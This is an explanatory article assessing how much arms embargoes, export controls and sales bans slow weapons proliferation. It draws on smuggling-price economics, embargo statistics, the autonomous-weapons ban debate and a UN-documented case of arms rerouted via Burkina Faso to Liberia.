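# How far banning the open sale of dangerous military technology slows its spread

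## How military technology spreads, and what a sales ban can change

Arms proliferation is the spread of weapons, and of the parts, software and know-how behind them, to states and armed groups that did not have them before. Governments try to slow it mostly by restricting trade. A sales ban is any rule that forbids commercial sale to some or all buyers. Some bans come from treaties, such as the conventions against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The UN, the EU and individual governments also impose arms embargoes, which ban the supply of weapons to a named state or armed group. Under an export control, exporters need a licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, and the licensing office can refuse it. A company can also impose its own ban by refusing customers it could legally serve.

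Nearly every sales ban leaks, but a leaky ban can still slow the spread of a weapon. Suppose a militia wants a hundred missiles and, under an embargo, gets ten of them, three years late and at four times the price. That embargo has done most of what anyone could have hoped for. A ban is therefore best judged by how much less the barred buyers get, how much more they pay and how much longer they wait.

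How much a sales ban slows the spread of a technology depends heavily on what the ban covers. Missiles have few legitimate civilian buyers, while cameras, chips and small drones have millions. Governments call products with both civilian and military uses dual-use goods, and the category seems to be growing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) examined facial recognition built into military and security equipment and concluded that technologies once classed as civilian may need to be reclassified as dual-use. Governments rarely want to ban dual-use goods outright, so they bar only certain buyers, and any permitted buyer could then supply a barred one.

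### The routes to a new holder

Weapons ordinarily change hands through licensed sales. The manufacturer finds a customer, often through a broker, a middleman who arranges the transfer, in many cases without owning or handling the goods. The manufacturer's government approves the export. The customer's government may have to provide an end-user certificate, which states who will receive the goods and includes a promise not to pass them on.

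That promise fails when lawfully sold goods are diverted to a buyer or use that nobody authorised. Diversion is hard to observe directly, but it can affect prices. *Ammunition leakage from military to civilian markets*, a study of Haiti from 2004 to 2012, compared market prices with monthly records of authorised ammunition shipments for the UN and the Haitian National Police. Official orders pushed civilian ammunition prices down. The two markets were supposed to be separate, so the most likely explanation is that some of the official ammunition was reaching the civilian market.

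Some transfers involve no sale, as when a government quietly arms an ally or a proxy, or teaches it to build what it lacks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, cites a press report that Iran's Quds Force trained militants to modify commercial drones for military use. Covert supply by states belongs to the grey market, which is trade outside the channels that the maker or its government has authorised, but not plainly illegal where it happens. A rule aimed at companies does not cover it. An arms embargo does forbid it, but the government breaking the embargo would also have to enforce it.

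The black market is trade that is illegal wherever it takes place. Its stock comes from theft, diversion and the leftovers of old wars. Rerouting is sending goods through a third country to hide or avoid a ban on the final destination. It can feed either market, since each leg may look lawful on its own. Sanctions on Russia led to a good deal of rerouting. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), from IISS, a London defence institute, found that the sanctions disrupted some supply channels and shifted buying towards countries outside the coalition applying them.

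Would-be buyers can also make weapons locally. In a well-known example, craft workshops in the arms bazaars of Pakistan's former tribal areas reproduce most industrial models of firearm.

The last route is copying. Unlike the other routes, it takes nothing from the original holder, because the new holder only reproduces a file or design. A stolen targeting program, unlike a stolen rifle, can be installed as many times as the thief wants. King's College London (2016) examined several cases in which intangible technology (broadly, know-how and data that can cross a border without a physical shipment) helped a weapons programme. It judged traditional export controls insufficient for such transfers and thought that new national laws and international mechanisms might be necessary.

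A sales ban directly closes only the licensed sale. It affects the other routes indirectly, and some of these effects help the technology spread. A ban that covers every buyer shrinks the stock of lawfully sold goods that can be diverted, while one that covers only some buyers leaves that stock in place. The black market remains open at a higher price, which makes home production more attractive. Covert gifts continue as before. Where there is foreign availability, meaning an equivalent product from a seller the ban does not bind, the barred buyer may switch suppliers with little difficulty. Leakage is the share of the banned supply that still reaches the barred buyer by any of these routes.

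### Five measures of slowing

The obvious way to measure a sales ban's effect is to compare how many units barred buyers get with how many they would have got without the ban. Nobody can observe the second number, which is one reason researchers use price instead.

The price premium is how much more a barred buyer pays than an ordinary buyer for the same good. There is decent evidence that obstacles to trade affect it. In *Weaponomics*, a World Bank working paper, Killicoat used field reports and journalists' accounts to build a price index for Kalashnikov rifles across countries, and found that the height of the barriers to illicit trade consistently helped to explain the differences in price. But prices also move with demand. In Afghanistan, according to Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch* (2013), the price of an AK-47 tripled during 2012 as people armed themselves ahead of the departure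 of NATO-led troops. In Libya, the price of one common military rifle fell from thousands of dollars at the height of the 2011 war to between 500 and 800 dollars in February 2012. Prices can swing like this without any change in an embargo, so the premium is meaningful only when both buyers' prices are from about the same time.

Delay is the time between when a buyer would have had the technology without the ban and when it actually gets it. How much a delay matters depends on how fast the technology ages. Waiting two years for a rifle design from the 1940s does a buyer little harm, but the same wait for a computer chip can use up most of the time in which the chip is worth having.

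A sales ban can lower the quality of the weapons people buy even if the number stays the same, for example by pushing buyers from factory-made rifles to local replicas. Small Arms Survey's informants asked dealers in Pakistan for prices every month from February 2011 to September 2012. An industrially made rifle of the AK-47 family averaged 1,205 dollars, and a locally made replica averaged 148. Both were available, often in the same market, and customers would pay about eight times as much for the factory rifle. Some of that gap reflects reputation, since local beliefs about a model also affect its price.

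The last measure is the number of holders, meaning how many states or armed groups have the technology at all. This number can be high when the total quantity is low, or low when the quantity is high. Fifty groups with ten armed drones each are a different problem from one group with ten thousand, and a ban might do a lot about one and very little about the other.

### Goods that someone has to make and move

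Economists have worked out how a ban acts on physical goods, mostly with illegal drugs in mind. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, start from the smuggler's costs. Competition drives the illegal price down to the least it costs, on average, to deliver one unit:

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Here c is the ordinary cost of the good, A is what the smuggler spends per unit on avoiding detection, F is the penalty per unit when the authorities catch a shipment, and θ is the odds of capture (the chance of capture divided by the chance of getting through). The factor 1 + θ appears because the smuggler has to send that many units, on average, for each one that arrives.

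In an invented example, a good costs 100 dollars in lawful trade, the smuggler spends 30 dollars on concealment, the authorities catch one shipment in five (so θ is 0.25), and the penalty is 150 dollars. The smuggled price is then 130 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 150 = 200 dollars, so the ban doubles the price. Of the increase, 30 dollars pays for concealment, 32.50 for goods lost on the way and 37.50 for penalties.

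Now suppose that smugglers raise their spending on concealment to 65 dollars, and the authorities catch only one shipment in ten. The price is still exactly 200 dollars, so the buyer buys the same amount as before. But for every hundred units that arrive, the authorities now seize 11 instead of 25. A minister reading the seizure figures would wrongly conclude that either smuggling or the customs service had collapsed.

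Seizure counts are often the only numbers a government has, but they cover only the shipments that officers caught. According to Underwood (2023), in *Using seizure data to measure the scope and scale of organized crime*, a seizure record may describe the goods, their amount and their route. It doesn't show how much got through, the price, when the buyer would otherwise have had the goods, or who holds them. For firearms, GI-TOC's *Measuring the scope and scale of illicit arms trafficking* (2024) points out that a rise or fall in the indicator may reflect changes in the market, in law enforcement effort, or in both. The RAND study *Sealing the Borders* found a similar problem with drugs. When the United States went after marijuana arriving by sea from Colombia, smugglers seem to have shifted to Mexican and home-grown supplies, which makes both the quantity seized and the interdiction rate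 flawed measures of success. To the extent that interdiction reduced drug use, it did so mainly by raising the price.

How much a higher price reduces purchases depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. If the elasticity e stays constant, then

quantity after the ban ÷ quantity before = (price after ÷ price before)^(−e)

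Doubling the price cuts purchases by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by half at an elasticity of 1. The price rises below are also invented, and they show how much more the price must rise to cut purchases when the buyer really wants the technology.

| Price after the ban | Cut in purchases at elasticity 0.5 | Cut in purchases at elasticity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times the old price | 29% | 50% |
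| 4 times | 50% | 75% |
| 10 times | 68% | 90% |
| 100 times | 90% | 99% |

There is some evidence on which column to read. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity for drugs at about one-half. For weapons, Tasiran and Smith (2005), in *The demand for arms imports*, estimated it at around 1 from the purchases of 52 countries between 1981 and 1999. A buyer with a fixed budget would also have an elasticity of 1, since it would buy half as much when the price doubled. The estimate deserves some caution, because Tasiran and Smith had no direct price data and instead used the ratio of two datasets, one recording the value of arms imports and the other their volume. The buyers they studied were also states, nearly all purchasing in the ordinary way. An armed group losing a war may well care less about price than a defence ministry does, which would push it towards the first column.

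The formula implies that at an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the price cuts the quantity sold by 29% but raises total spending by 41%, so the smuggling business grows even while the ban is working. Becker and colleagues show more generally that enforcement draws resources into an illegal trade whenever demand is inelastic (an elasticity below 1). The formula also assumes that demand does not change. If a war doubles the amount a group would buy at any given price, and the ban doubles the price, then at an elasticity of 1 the group ends up with as many weapons as before the war, and an observer who counts only weapons will wrongly conclude that the ban had no effect.

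### Goods that copy themselves

This arithmetic doesn't fit software very well. Once a program gets out, each further copy costs almost nothing, and smugglers have no lost shipments to pay for. The spread of software therefore depends mainly on whether and when a first copy gets out.

Suppose that N organisations lawfully hold the program and that each has the same small chance p of leaking it in any one year, through theft, a careless employee or a deliberate sale. The chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is

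1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 2%, again an invented figure, the chance of a leak within a year is about 64% with 50 holders and about 10% with 5. On average, the first leak comes in the second year with 50 holders and after about a decade with 5.

A sales ban on a copyable good delays a leak by keeping the number of holders, N, small. If each holder has the same yearly chance of a leak, p, then five holders over ten years run the same total risk as fifty holders over one. A ban that arrives after the program has been on open sale for years can protect little, however strict it is. Better security at each holder also helps, but with 50 holders, halving p to 1% still leaves a 39% chance of a leak every year.

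The model is crude and can either understate or overstate the spread. It treats leaks as independent, although one flaw in a widely used piece of security software could expose many holders in the same week. It also ignores the possibility that an outsider writes an equivalent program from scratch, which no limit on N can prevent. On the other hand, a thief with a leaked file still needs hardware to run it on and people who can make the two work together, and the first model applies to hardware.

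### The argument over autonomous weapons

That split between code and hardware recurs in a long dispute over whether a ban would keep autonomous weapons from spreading, especially to armed groups. Once activated, these weapons select and engage targets without further human intervention.

Russell, who has campaigned for a treaty for about a decade, concedes half of the sceptics' case. Civilian drones can already steer around obstacles and lock on to particular people, and once someone adapts that software for killing, Russell writes, "There is no practical way to prevent the spread of this code." Russell also sees no obvious way to stop an armed group from building a few such weapons at home, but worries more about attacks that use large numbers of them. The supply of pilots limits the size of an attack with remote-controlled drones, and autonomous weapons remove that limit. In a longer essay,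 *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) imagines a weapon so small that a shipping container could hold a million of them, and calls the scenario speculative.

Russell's proposed remedy therefore targets the physical machines. Manufacturers of civilian drones would have to check who their customers are and make the aircraft possible to disable, and governments would watch for anyone accumulating components in bulk. These measures are modelled on the limits on how much uranium a private buyer may hold and the monitoring that keeps industrial chemicals out of weapons. Russell adds that they are pointless if armed groups can get finished autonomous weapons from the factory, and cites Libya as an example. According to the UN, Turkish-made attack drones reached non-state fighters there, who used them in 2020 despite an arms embargo. Russell therefore calls for a treaty that also binds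 the makers of such weapons.

In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch argues for stopping autonomous weapons before they can be sold, by banning their development and production, because weapons that nobody makes cannot spread. In its view, regulation alone would leave arsenals of weapons that repressive governments and armed groups could eventually obtain. It also expects stigma to restrain many of the states that never sign a ban. Human Rights Watch renewed the call in *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). However, the UN forum that has discussed the subject for over ten years works by consensus, so a single great power can block a decision, as *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) notes.

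Thomas Callender argues in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* (2017), a commentary for the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, that a ban "would only serve to limit lawful nations" while rogue states and armed groups carried on. He notes that small programmable drones were already on sale online and that a phone could recognise a face. The ethicist Wendell Wallach supports a ban, but in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, he acknowledges a similar obstacle. Such weapons will be fairly easy to assemble from civilian technology, he writes, so nobody can effectively stop them from reaching non-state actors. He adds that the difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one may be a few lines of code, which an owner could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards.

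Callender and Russell disagree less than they seem to. Callender's evidence shows that a determined group can get some autonomous weapons, which bears on how many groups will have them. Russell agrees, and predicts a black market if governments ban only the small anti-personnel types. But Russell's claim is about quantity. A drone for sale in an online shop does not settle whether a militia could buy fifty thousand without anyone noticing, though Russell has not shown that it couldn't. The uranium comparison is weak because a great many people have an innocent reason to want a drone and very few have one to want uranium.

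Some kinds of autonomous weapon spread more easily than others. Russell separates weapons that armed groups build themselves using civilian products from those they get ready-made from a manufacturer. RUSI, a London defence think tank, draws a similar line in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* and adds a third class for the most elaborate systems. Home-built systems use widely available software, parts and skills. RUSI rates them the most likely to spread but individually the least dangerous to a modern army, because they are often fragile. Military systems sold off the shelf are spreading quickly to anyone with enough money, including armed groups, and cost is the main limit on their spread. The most elaborate systems, which RUSI calls "boutique", are so expensive to develop and maintain that they are unlikely to spread beyond the wealthiest states for now. RUSI regards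 the spread of autonomous weapons in general as inevitable.

A sales ban is most effective against off-the-shelf weapons, which have a manufacturer and a sales record, and whose price already holds buyers back. It can affect home-built weapons only through their parts, and only if those parts are scarce or someone is watching for bulk orders. But the boundary between the two can move. Once a company sells targeting software and the small computer that runs it as a finished unit, a group without engineers can buy the part of a home-built weapon that is hardest to make, and a ban can cover that purchase.

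## Arms embargoes on states: what the statistics show

Before 1990 the UN Security Council had imposed only two mandatory arms embargoes, on Rhodesia and South Africa. It imposed 27 between 1990 and 2006, and in 2019 the UN, the EU and other groups of states had a total of 34 in force. There are now enough embargoes for researchers to estimate what embargoed states would otherwise have imported, by comparing their imports with what the same states, or similar ones, import without an embargo.

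Whether an embargo works depends on what the governments imposing it wanted. In *A quantitative analysis of arms embargoes*, Brzoska (2009) measured separately whether the target changed its policy, whether the flow of arms to it changed, and whether the governments that imposed the embargo were satisfied. Brzoska (2008), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes*, concluded that embargoes rarely change a target's policies by themselves. But a government that ignores every demand may still run short of ammunition, and the flow of arms is the measure that matters for the spread of weapons.

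### The 27 UN embargoes of 1990–2006

*United Nations Arms Embargoes*, a joint SIPRI and Uppsala University study by Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, reviews all 27 embargoes but gives no single percentage for the fall in arms flows. Its case studies, which cover 17 of the embargoes, mostly explain why the effect varied so much.

Some embargoed states hardly wanted the small arms they were denied. The embargoes on North Korea and Iran were mainly about nuclear and missile technology, and neither country was seeking rifles as a government fighting a civil war would. Others already had plenty. When Yugoslavia broke up, its army and territorial forces held about 2.3 million rifles, and the country had its own arms industry. Serb forces were so well armed that they reportedly supported the embargo, while the republics trying to leave had to buy on the black market.

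In Liberia the embargo worked intermittently. The fighters kept little ammunition and depended on regular shipments, so losing one mattered. During the first civil war (1989–96), ammunition shortages coincided with peace talks, and the fighting resumed when the shipments did. In August 2003 Nigerian peacekeepers seized a shipment reportedly meant for President Charles Taylor's forces, while his opponents were still receiving shipments. Taylor left office that month. Fruchart and colleagues give the embargo some of the credit, though it helped that more was getting through to his opponents than to him. They also conclude that the West African embargoes never made small arms and ammunition expensive enough to push the fighters into a lasting settlement.

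The embargo on Eritrea and Ethiopia, which ran from May 2000 to May 2001, is one of the few that show signs of a delay. Fruchart and colleagues report that Eritrea began receiving Russian combat aircraft again in the year the embargo ended, and Ethiopia two years later. Nobody knows when the aircraft would have arrived without the embargo. It may have delayed Eritrea's deliveries by about a year, and Ethiopia's longer wait probably had other causes too.

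### How much less embargoed states import

To get a percentage, researchers need many countries and many years. Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2022), in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, used a gravity model, the standard tool for working out what raises or lowers trade between countries. The name comes from Newton. Two countries trade more the larger their economies are, and less the further apart they are:

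trade between two countries ≈ constant × (size of one × size of the other) ÷ distance

"Distance" here stands for anything that makes trade harder. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so researchers can include other influences as added terms. One of these is a variable that equals 1 in years when the importer is under an embargo and 0 in other years. Its coefficient in the regression measures how far trade under an embargo falls below what the rest of the model predicts.

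The data were 79,245 yearly totals of small-arms trade, in dollars, between 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017, mostly from exporters' customs records. "Small arms" here ranges from pistols to portable anti-tank launchers and includes ammunition. Each pair of countries had its own baseline, so the model in effect compares Italy's sales to a country during an embargo with Italy's sales to the same country in other years. Baronchelli and colleagues also adjusted for the importer's military spending and for civil war, which raised imports by about 20%. Without the adjustment for war, that extra demand would hide part of the embargo's effect.

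The table shows their estimates. The last column gives the 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Who imposed the embargo | Estimated change in recorded small-arms imports | Range the data allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any group of states | −33% | −47% to −15% |
| EU | −37% | −51% to −19% |
| UN | −21% | −44% to +10% |

The best estimate for UN embargoes is a fall of about a fifth, but the data are too noisy to exclude zero, so the result is not statistically significant. The lack of significance does not prove that UN embargoes do nothing. For military arms alone (without sporting guns), the estimated fall is 27%, which is significant only by a looser test.

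Baronchelli and colleagues conclude that EU embargoes work better than UN ones, and suggest that a small, cohesive group finds it easier to keep its members in line. That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The two ranges overlap heavily, and judging by the paper's averages, about three-quarters of the records from countries under a UN embargo also come from countries under an EU one. The UN group also includes voluntary embargoes, which only ask states to stop supplying arms. Of the 27 mandatory embargoes that Fruchart and colleagues list, eight named only non-governmental forces, in countries such as Angola and Lebanon, whose governments could still import arms lawfully. If the trade data count such a country as embargoed, its government's lawful purchases make the UN embargo look weaker than it was.

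The overall estimate varies somewhat with the method. Weighting the comparison group to resemble the embargoed countries, for example in regime type and conflict, gave an estimate of 29%. Dropping the records that may include other military equipment, roughly a quarter of the total, gave about 23%. A fall of between a quarter and a third seems a fair reading.

The true fall in lawful supply may be larger. The dataset includes only years in which a pair of countries recorded a transfer, so when an embargo ends a sale altogether, the pair drops out for that year instead of counting as zero. The dataset also records transfers in dollars, so if embargoed buyers pay more for each rifle, their spending falls by less than the number of rifles they get. If prices rose by 20%, for example, a one-third fall in spending would mean a 44% fall in rifles. But the calculation could also overstate the fall,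 because it counts every pair equally. A country that lost ten minor suppliers and kept one major one would look heavily embargoed, though it might still be buying nearly as much as before.

Other researchers have reached quite different estimates. Brzoska, for instance, estimated a 39% fall in arms imports under UN, EU and US embargoes. Klomp (2025), in *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?*, pooled over 150 such estimates in a meta-regression. This is a regression in which each earlier estimate is one observation and the explanatory variables are features of the studies, such as the type of weapon or who imposed the embargo. It gives an average effect and shows which features go with larger effects.

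Klomp's average effect was weak, though statistically significant. The estimates varied a great deal, however, and comprehensive, mandatory embargoes imposed by many states substantially cut transfers of major conventional arms, such as aircraft and armoured vehicles. The effect was strongest in the first year. A meta-regression cannot correct flaws that the original studies share, and many of these studies use the same few databases, so the 150 estimates amount to far fewer than 150 independent tests. Research on economic sanctions in general gives another reason for caution. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025) write in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* that, after almost four decades of such research, there is still no consensus on how strongly the main factors affect success, or even in which direction.

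Klomp's finding seems to conflict with the weak UN result for small arms, since UN embargoes have the most senders. The most likely explanation is the type of weapon. In a study of embargoes from 1981 to 2004 by the political scientist Erickson, five countries supplied about 80% of the world's major conventional arms. If those five stop selling, a buyer of fighter aircraft has few other suppliers. Rifles and cartridges come from many more countries, and old stocks of them are widespread.

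The strong first-year effect has at least two possible explanations. The embargo may erode as the target finds new routes or starts making weapons at home, a possibility Fruchart and colleagues raise while noting that enforcement might also improve with time. Alternatively, arms deliveries may have risen just before the embargo. Fruchart and colleagues found that deliveries of major arms to Eritrea and Ethiopia, and to Sudan, rose significantly between the public threat of an embargo and its start, under contracts that predated the threat. A country that has just received new aircraft would probably buy fewer the next year anyway.

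### Do the senders obey?

A country's total arms imports do not show which exporters stopped selling to it. Under an EU embargo, for example, the remaining imports might come from EU members breaking their own rules or from countries that the rules do not bind. Erickson (2013), in *Stopping the legal flow of weapons*, therefore paired 22 leading arms exporters with 189 possible buyers and recorded, for each pair and year, whether the exporter had committed itself to an embargo on that buyer. For major weapons, Erickson used SIPRI's estimates of the volume of each transfer. The small-arms records were too rough to measure volume, so they show only whether any transfer took place.

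On average, exporters sold less to the states they had embargoed. That surprised many specialists, who had blamed the poor reputation of embargoes on cheating by the senders. Exporters could profit by ignoring their commitments, and hardly anyone could punish them. Company accounts also provide some support for the finding. Klomp (2024), in *Targeting profits*, found that the revenues of major defence companies dropped significantly after an embargo began, which would be odd if they had kept selling as before.

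Average compliance with embargoes can be decent while a lot of weapons still reach particular countries, because one determined exporter can be enough to keep a small army supplied. Erickson opens with the embargoes on Iraq during its war with Iran. By 1989 Britain, Spain, Italy and Germany, among others, had violated their own export prohibitions, and in 1991 coalition soldiers faced Iraqi troops who carried weapons made in coalition countries. Fruchart and colleagues found that in 9 of the 21 cases in which a UN embargo was publicly threatened between 1990 and 2006, at least one permanent member of the Security Council gave the target military support after the threat.

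### Extra weapons next door

Customs records assign each weapon to the country named on its papers. If a dealer uses a false certificate to ship rifles to an embargoed state through its neighbour, the records show an ordinary sale to the neighbour but not the onward shipment. They also omit gifts from friendly intelligence services and stocks looted from armouries. Fruchart and colleagues found that most violations involved small arms and ammunition, often from surplus stockpiles in Europe. Recorded imports could therefore fall by a third while actual deliveries fall much less.

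If neighbours import weapons on an embargoed state's behalf, their own recorded imports should rise. Ben Radford tested this in a Predictive Heuristics blog post, *Friends and Neighbors in the Arms Trade*. He estimated that countries next to an embargoed state imported 38% more arms, by value, than they otherwise would have, and that embargoed states imported 63% less. One reader objected that most embargoes probably hit countries in civil war, and that neighbours of any civil war buy guns to defend themselves. Radford answered that the analysis could allow for wars in neighbouring countries, and that wars and embargoes coincided only loosely in the data.

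*Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021) addresses this objection by studying only countries with a war next door, from 1960 to 2018. It compares those whose warring neighbour was under a mandatory UN or EU embargo with those whose warring neighbour was not. Both groups had reason to be afraid, so fear alone should not explain a difference between them. Imports of major weapons rose by about 70% more in the embargo group.

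They also tested possible explanations for the increase. An exporter that sold less to an embargoed state tended to sell more to that state's neighbours. The neighbours were no more likely than other states to be involved in a war between states, which is evidence against the idea that an embargoed state becomes a greater military threat. The increase appeared only where the neighbour and the embargoed state were not hostile to each other, as one would expect if some of the weapons were crossing the border into the embargoed state.

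Bove and Böhmelt acknowledge that they cannot say what share of the extra weapons went on to the embargoed state. Some of the increase may instead come from manufacturers who lost one customer and looked for another nearby. The 70% estimate is also shaky because it is sensitive to years in which a country imported nothing. Such a year enters the calculation as zero on a logarithmic scale, where an ordinary year is around 18. If neighbours of embargoed states had one fewer such year in every hundred, that alone would account for about a third of the estimated effect.

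Baronchelli and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small arms but found that an extra embargoed neighbour made no measurable difference to a country's imports. When they counted only UN embargoes, recorded imports were about 10% lower for each embargoed neighbour. They also checked whether dealers were relabelling military weapons as sporting guns, which many embargoes do not cover, and found no rise in sporting-gun imports under an embargo. They do not consider this check conclusive, because civil war raised sporting-gun imports by about 35%.

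The types of weapons counted are a poor explanation for the disagreement between the studies. Bove and Böhmelt mainly count weapons such as tanks and aircraft, while Baronchelli and colleagues count weapons such as rifles. That difference should push the results the other way. Rifles are much easier to smuggle across a border, so a leak through neighbouring countries ought to show up in small arms first. Bove and Böhmelt also got the same result when they reran their test on the number of small-arms deals.

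Differences in method also help explain the results. Baronchelli and colleagues count any embargoed neighbour, including countries at peace, where there may be little demand for smuggled guns, and this dilutes any effect. Their model also compares each supplier's sales to a country with its past sales to that country, so it largely misses suppliers that had never sold there before the embargo, which are the ones a smuggler might use. Bove and Böhmelt would catch those suppliers because they count all of a country's imports together, but they would also count tanks that a government bought for its own defence.

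Some redirection through neighbours probably does happen, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Import totals don't show whether the neighbours keep the extra weapons or pass them on. Suppose a country and its two neighbours each import $100 million worth of arms a year. On Radford's figures, an embargo would reduce the target's imports by $63 million and increase the neighbours' by $76 million between them. The embargo would cut the target's supply by 63% if the neighbours kept all the extra weapons, but would not cut it at all if they passed them all on.

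### What investors seemed to know

Another approach is to look for signs that arms makers profit from embargoed wars. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, started from the idea that well-informed investors may know about illegal sales even when the public does not. If fighting suddenly gets worse in an embargoed country, shares in an arms maker that obeys the embargo should fall, because the embargo will probably last longer and delay lawful sales. Shares in a company that is selling illegally should rise, because demand for its weapons has increased.

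"Detecting Illegal Arms Trade", by Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara, covers eight countries under UN embargo between 1990 and 2005: Angola, Ethiopia, Liberia, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Sudan and Yugoslavia. The researchers identified 18 surprising events in these countries, eight that intensified a conflict and ten that eased it. They then measured how the share prices of 153 arms makers moved over the three days around each event, after subtracting the movement that the wider stock market would predict. They had no direct information on which companies might be breaking the embargoes, so they grouped the companies by how corrupt their home countries were.

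When fighting got worse, shares of companies in low-corruption countries fell by about 0.4% on average, and those in high-corruption countries rose by about 0.7%. When fighting eased, the pattern reversed. Shares in the high-corruption group moved in the direction expected from illegal trade in 13 of the 18 events, rising in seven of the eight that intensified a conflict and falling in six of the ten that eased one. Coin tosses would match 13 or more times about one time in twenty, so the count alone is only suggestive.

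The comparison with events outside embargoes is more persuasive. DellaVigna and La Ferrara checked 33 such events and found no gap between the two groups. If arms makers were gaining from distant wars for innocent reasons, such as new orders from worried governments nearby, the gap should have appeared in these events too.

The test is limited as evidence of smuggling because it measures what investors expected, and investors can be wrong. It also cannot distinguish a company that breaks the embargo from one that sells to a middleman who breaks it. Its results are averages, so they cannot show whether a particular company broke the embargo. DellaVigna and La Ferrara looked separately for individual companies whose shares reacted suspiciously more than once in the same war. They found 23 combinations of company and country, 14 of them involving companies from low-corruption countries, but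 chose not to name the companies. UN investigators' reports could not confirm the suspicions, because they mostly named brokers and mentioned none of the companies in the sample.

The test also does not measure the quantity of weapons sold. DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimated illegal profits at around 2 million dollars a year for a typical company in a high-corruption country, but they had to assume how much each event raised demand. The sample leaves out sellers without publicly traded shares. Surplus stock, such as old rifles from a state warehouse, seems to have been a large part of the illegal trade, but selling it would not raise a manufacturer's share price.

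Arms makers in low-corruption countries lost value when a war dragged on, which suggests that embargoes restrained at least some sellers. If embargoes had restrained no one, these companies would have had no lawful sales to wait for, and so no reason to lose value. Their losses fit with Erickson's finding that most exporters comply.

### Which states get embargoed

Governments are selective about which states they embargo. According to SIPRI figures in Oxfam's *UN Arms Embargoes*, only eight of the 57 major armed conflicts between 1990 and 2001 were subject to a UN embargo. In a later study of how states punish violations of security norms, Erickson found that states may adjust enforcement to accommodate important relationships. Baronchelli and colleagues raise the same concern about their own data, since large buyers may be harder to embargo than small ones, and a powerful EU member might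 be able to protect an important customer.

If embargoes mostly fall on states that were already hard to supply or unprofitable, some of the measured effect may have other causes. The gravity model compares each pair of countries with its own past, so a state that has always bought little does not count as a success. The model cannot fully account for a state whose suppliers were already backing away, perhaps because it was running out of money or had become an embarrassment. Weighting the comparison group to resemble the embargoed countries reduced the estimated fall only from 33% to 29%, so measured differences between the countries explain little of it. The weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much a particular exporter valued the relationship.

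Arms transfers after an embargo ends are a rough indication of whether it had been preventing purchases. Fruchart and colleagues found no significant transfers to Angola, Haiti, the rump Yugoslavia or Libya between the end of each embargo and the end of 2006, which suggests that those embargoes had not been holding back many orders. Yugoslavia is weaker evidence because it could meet its own needs. In Iraq, Rwanda and Sierra Leone, however, government forces did equip themselves once the blanket embargoes ended, so those embargoes had probably been limiting their purchases.

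Selection could also make embargoes look weaker than they are. If the threat of an embargo makes a government back down, no embargo follows and the success never enters the data. This seems to be rare. Fruchart and colleagues studied 21 threats and counted two as successful, against North Korea in 1993 and against Eritrea and Ethiopia in 2005, and neither success lasted.

The larger difficulty is that these figures may not apply to buyers that exporters are less willing to lose. The fall of roughly a quarter to a third came when exporters gave up customers that most of them could do without. The EU does embargo one very large buyer, China, but the embargo refers only to "arms" in general terms, and Austria, Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain went on selling China sporting guns.

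## Sales to armed groups: arms brokers and shoulder-fired missiles

Hardly any government will license a manufacturer to sell weapons to armed groups, so many of these groups rely on brokers. A broker can live in one country and arrange for a factory in a second country to sell to a buyer in a third. The goods never enter the broker's own country, so its ordinary export controls do not apply. Small Arms Survey's *Fuelling the Flames* (2001) reported that nobody knew how many arms brokers there were or what share of illicit deals they arranged. Much of the best evidence comes from a few deals that UN investigators reconstructed flight by flight.

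### How weapons reached Liberia

Liberia had been under a UN arms embargo since 1992. A separate embargo covered the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel group in neighbouring Sierra Leone that Charles Taylor's Liberian government was supplying. In 2000 the UN appointed a panel of experts to find out how the weapons got through, and published the findings in *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2000). The panel accepted a finding only if at least two credible and independent sources supported it.

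One of the best-documented cases began in February 1999, when the head of Burkina Faso's presidential guard signed an end-user certificate for a consignment of weapons. The certificate listed the country's defence ministry as the final user and authorised a broker, a company in Gibraltar, to buy the weapons. Ukraine licensed the sale after its state arms exporter received the certificate, and on 13 March a Ukrainian cargo airline flew 68 tons of weapons to Burkina Faso's capital, Ouagadougou. The cargo included anti-tank weapons and surface-to-air missiles.

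Up to then the paperwork was in order. Three days later a private jet began carrying the weapons on to Liberia. Its owner, a business partner of Taylor's, had also offered it to him as a presidential jet. It was fitted out for VIPs and had little cargo space, so the job took at least six flights, and eyewitnesses reported that a second plane carried part of the load. Burkina Faso's government denied re-exporting anything and showed the panel weapons it said were the shipment. But the panel had flight records, photographs of the loading and testimony from people who had been on board.

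Customs records don't show this kind of rerouting. The broker and the airlines did most of the work, but the deal depended on the officer who signed the certificate. If Ukraine had called Ouagadougou to check the certificate, someone there could have confirmed it was genuine.

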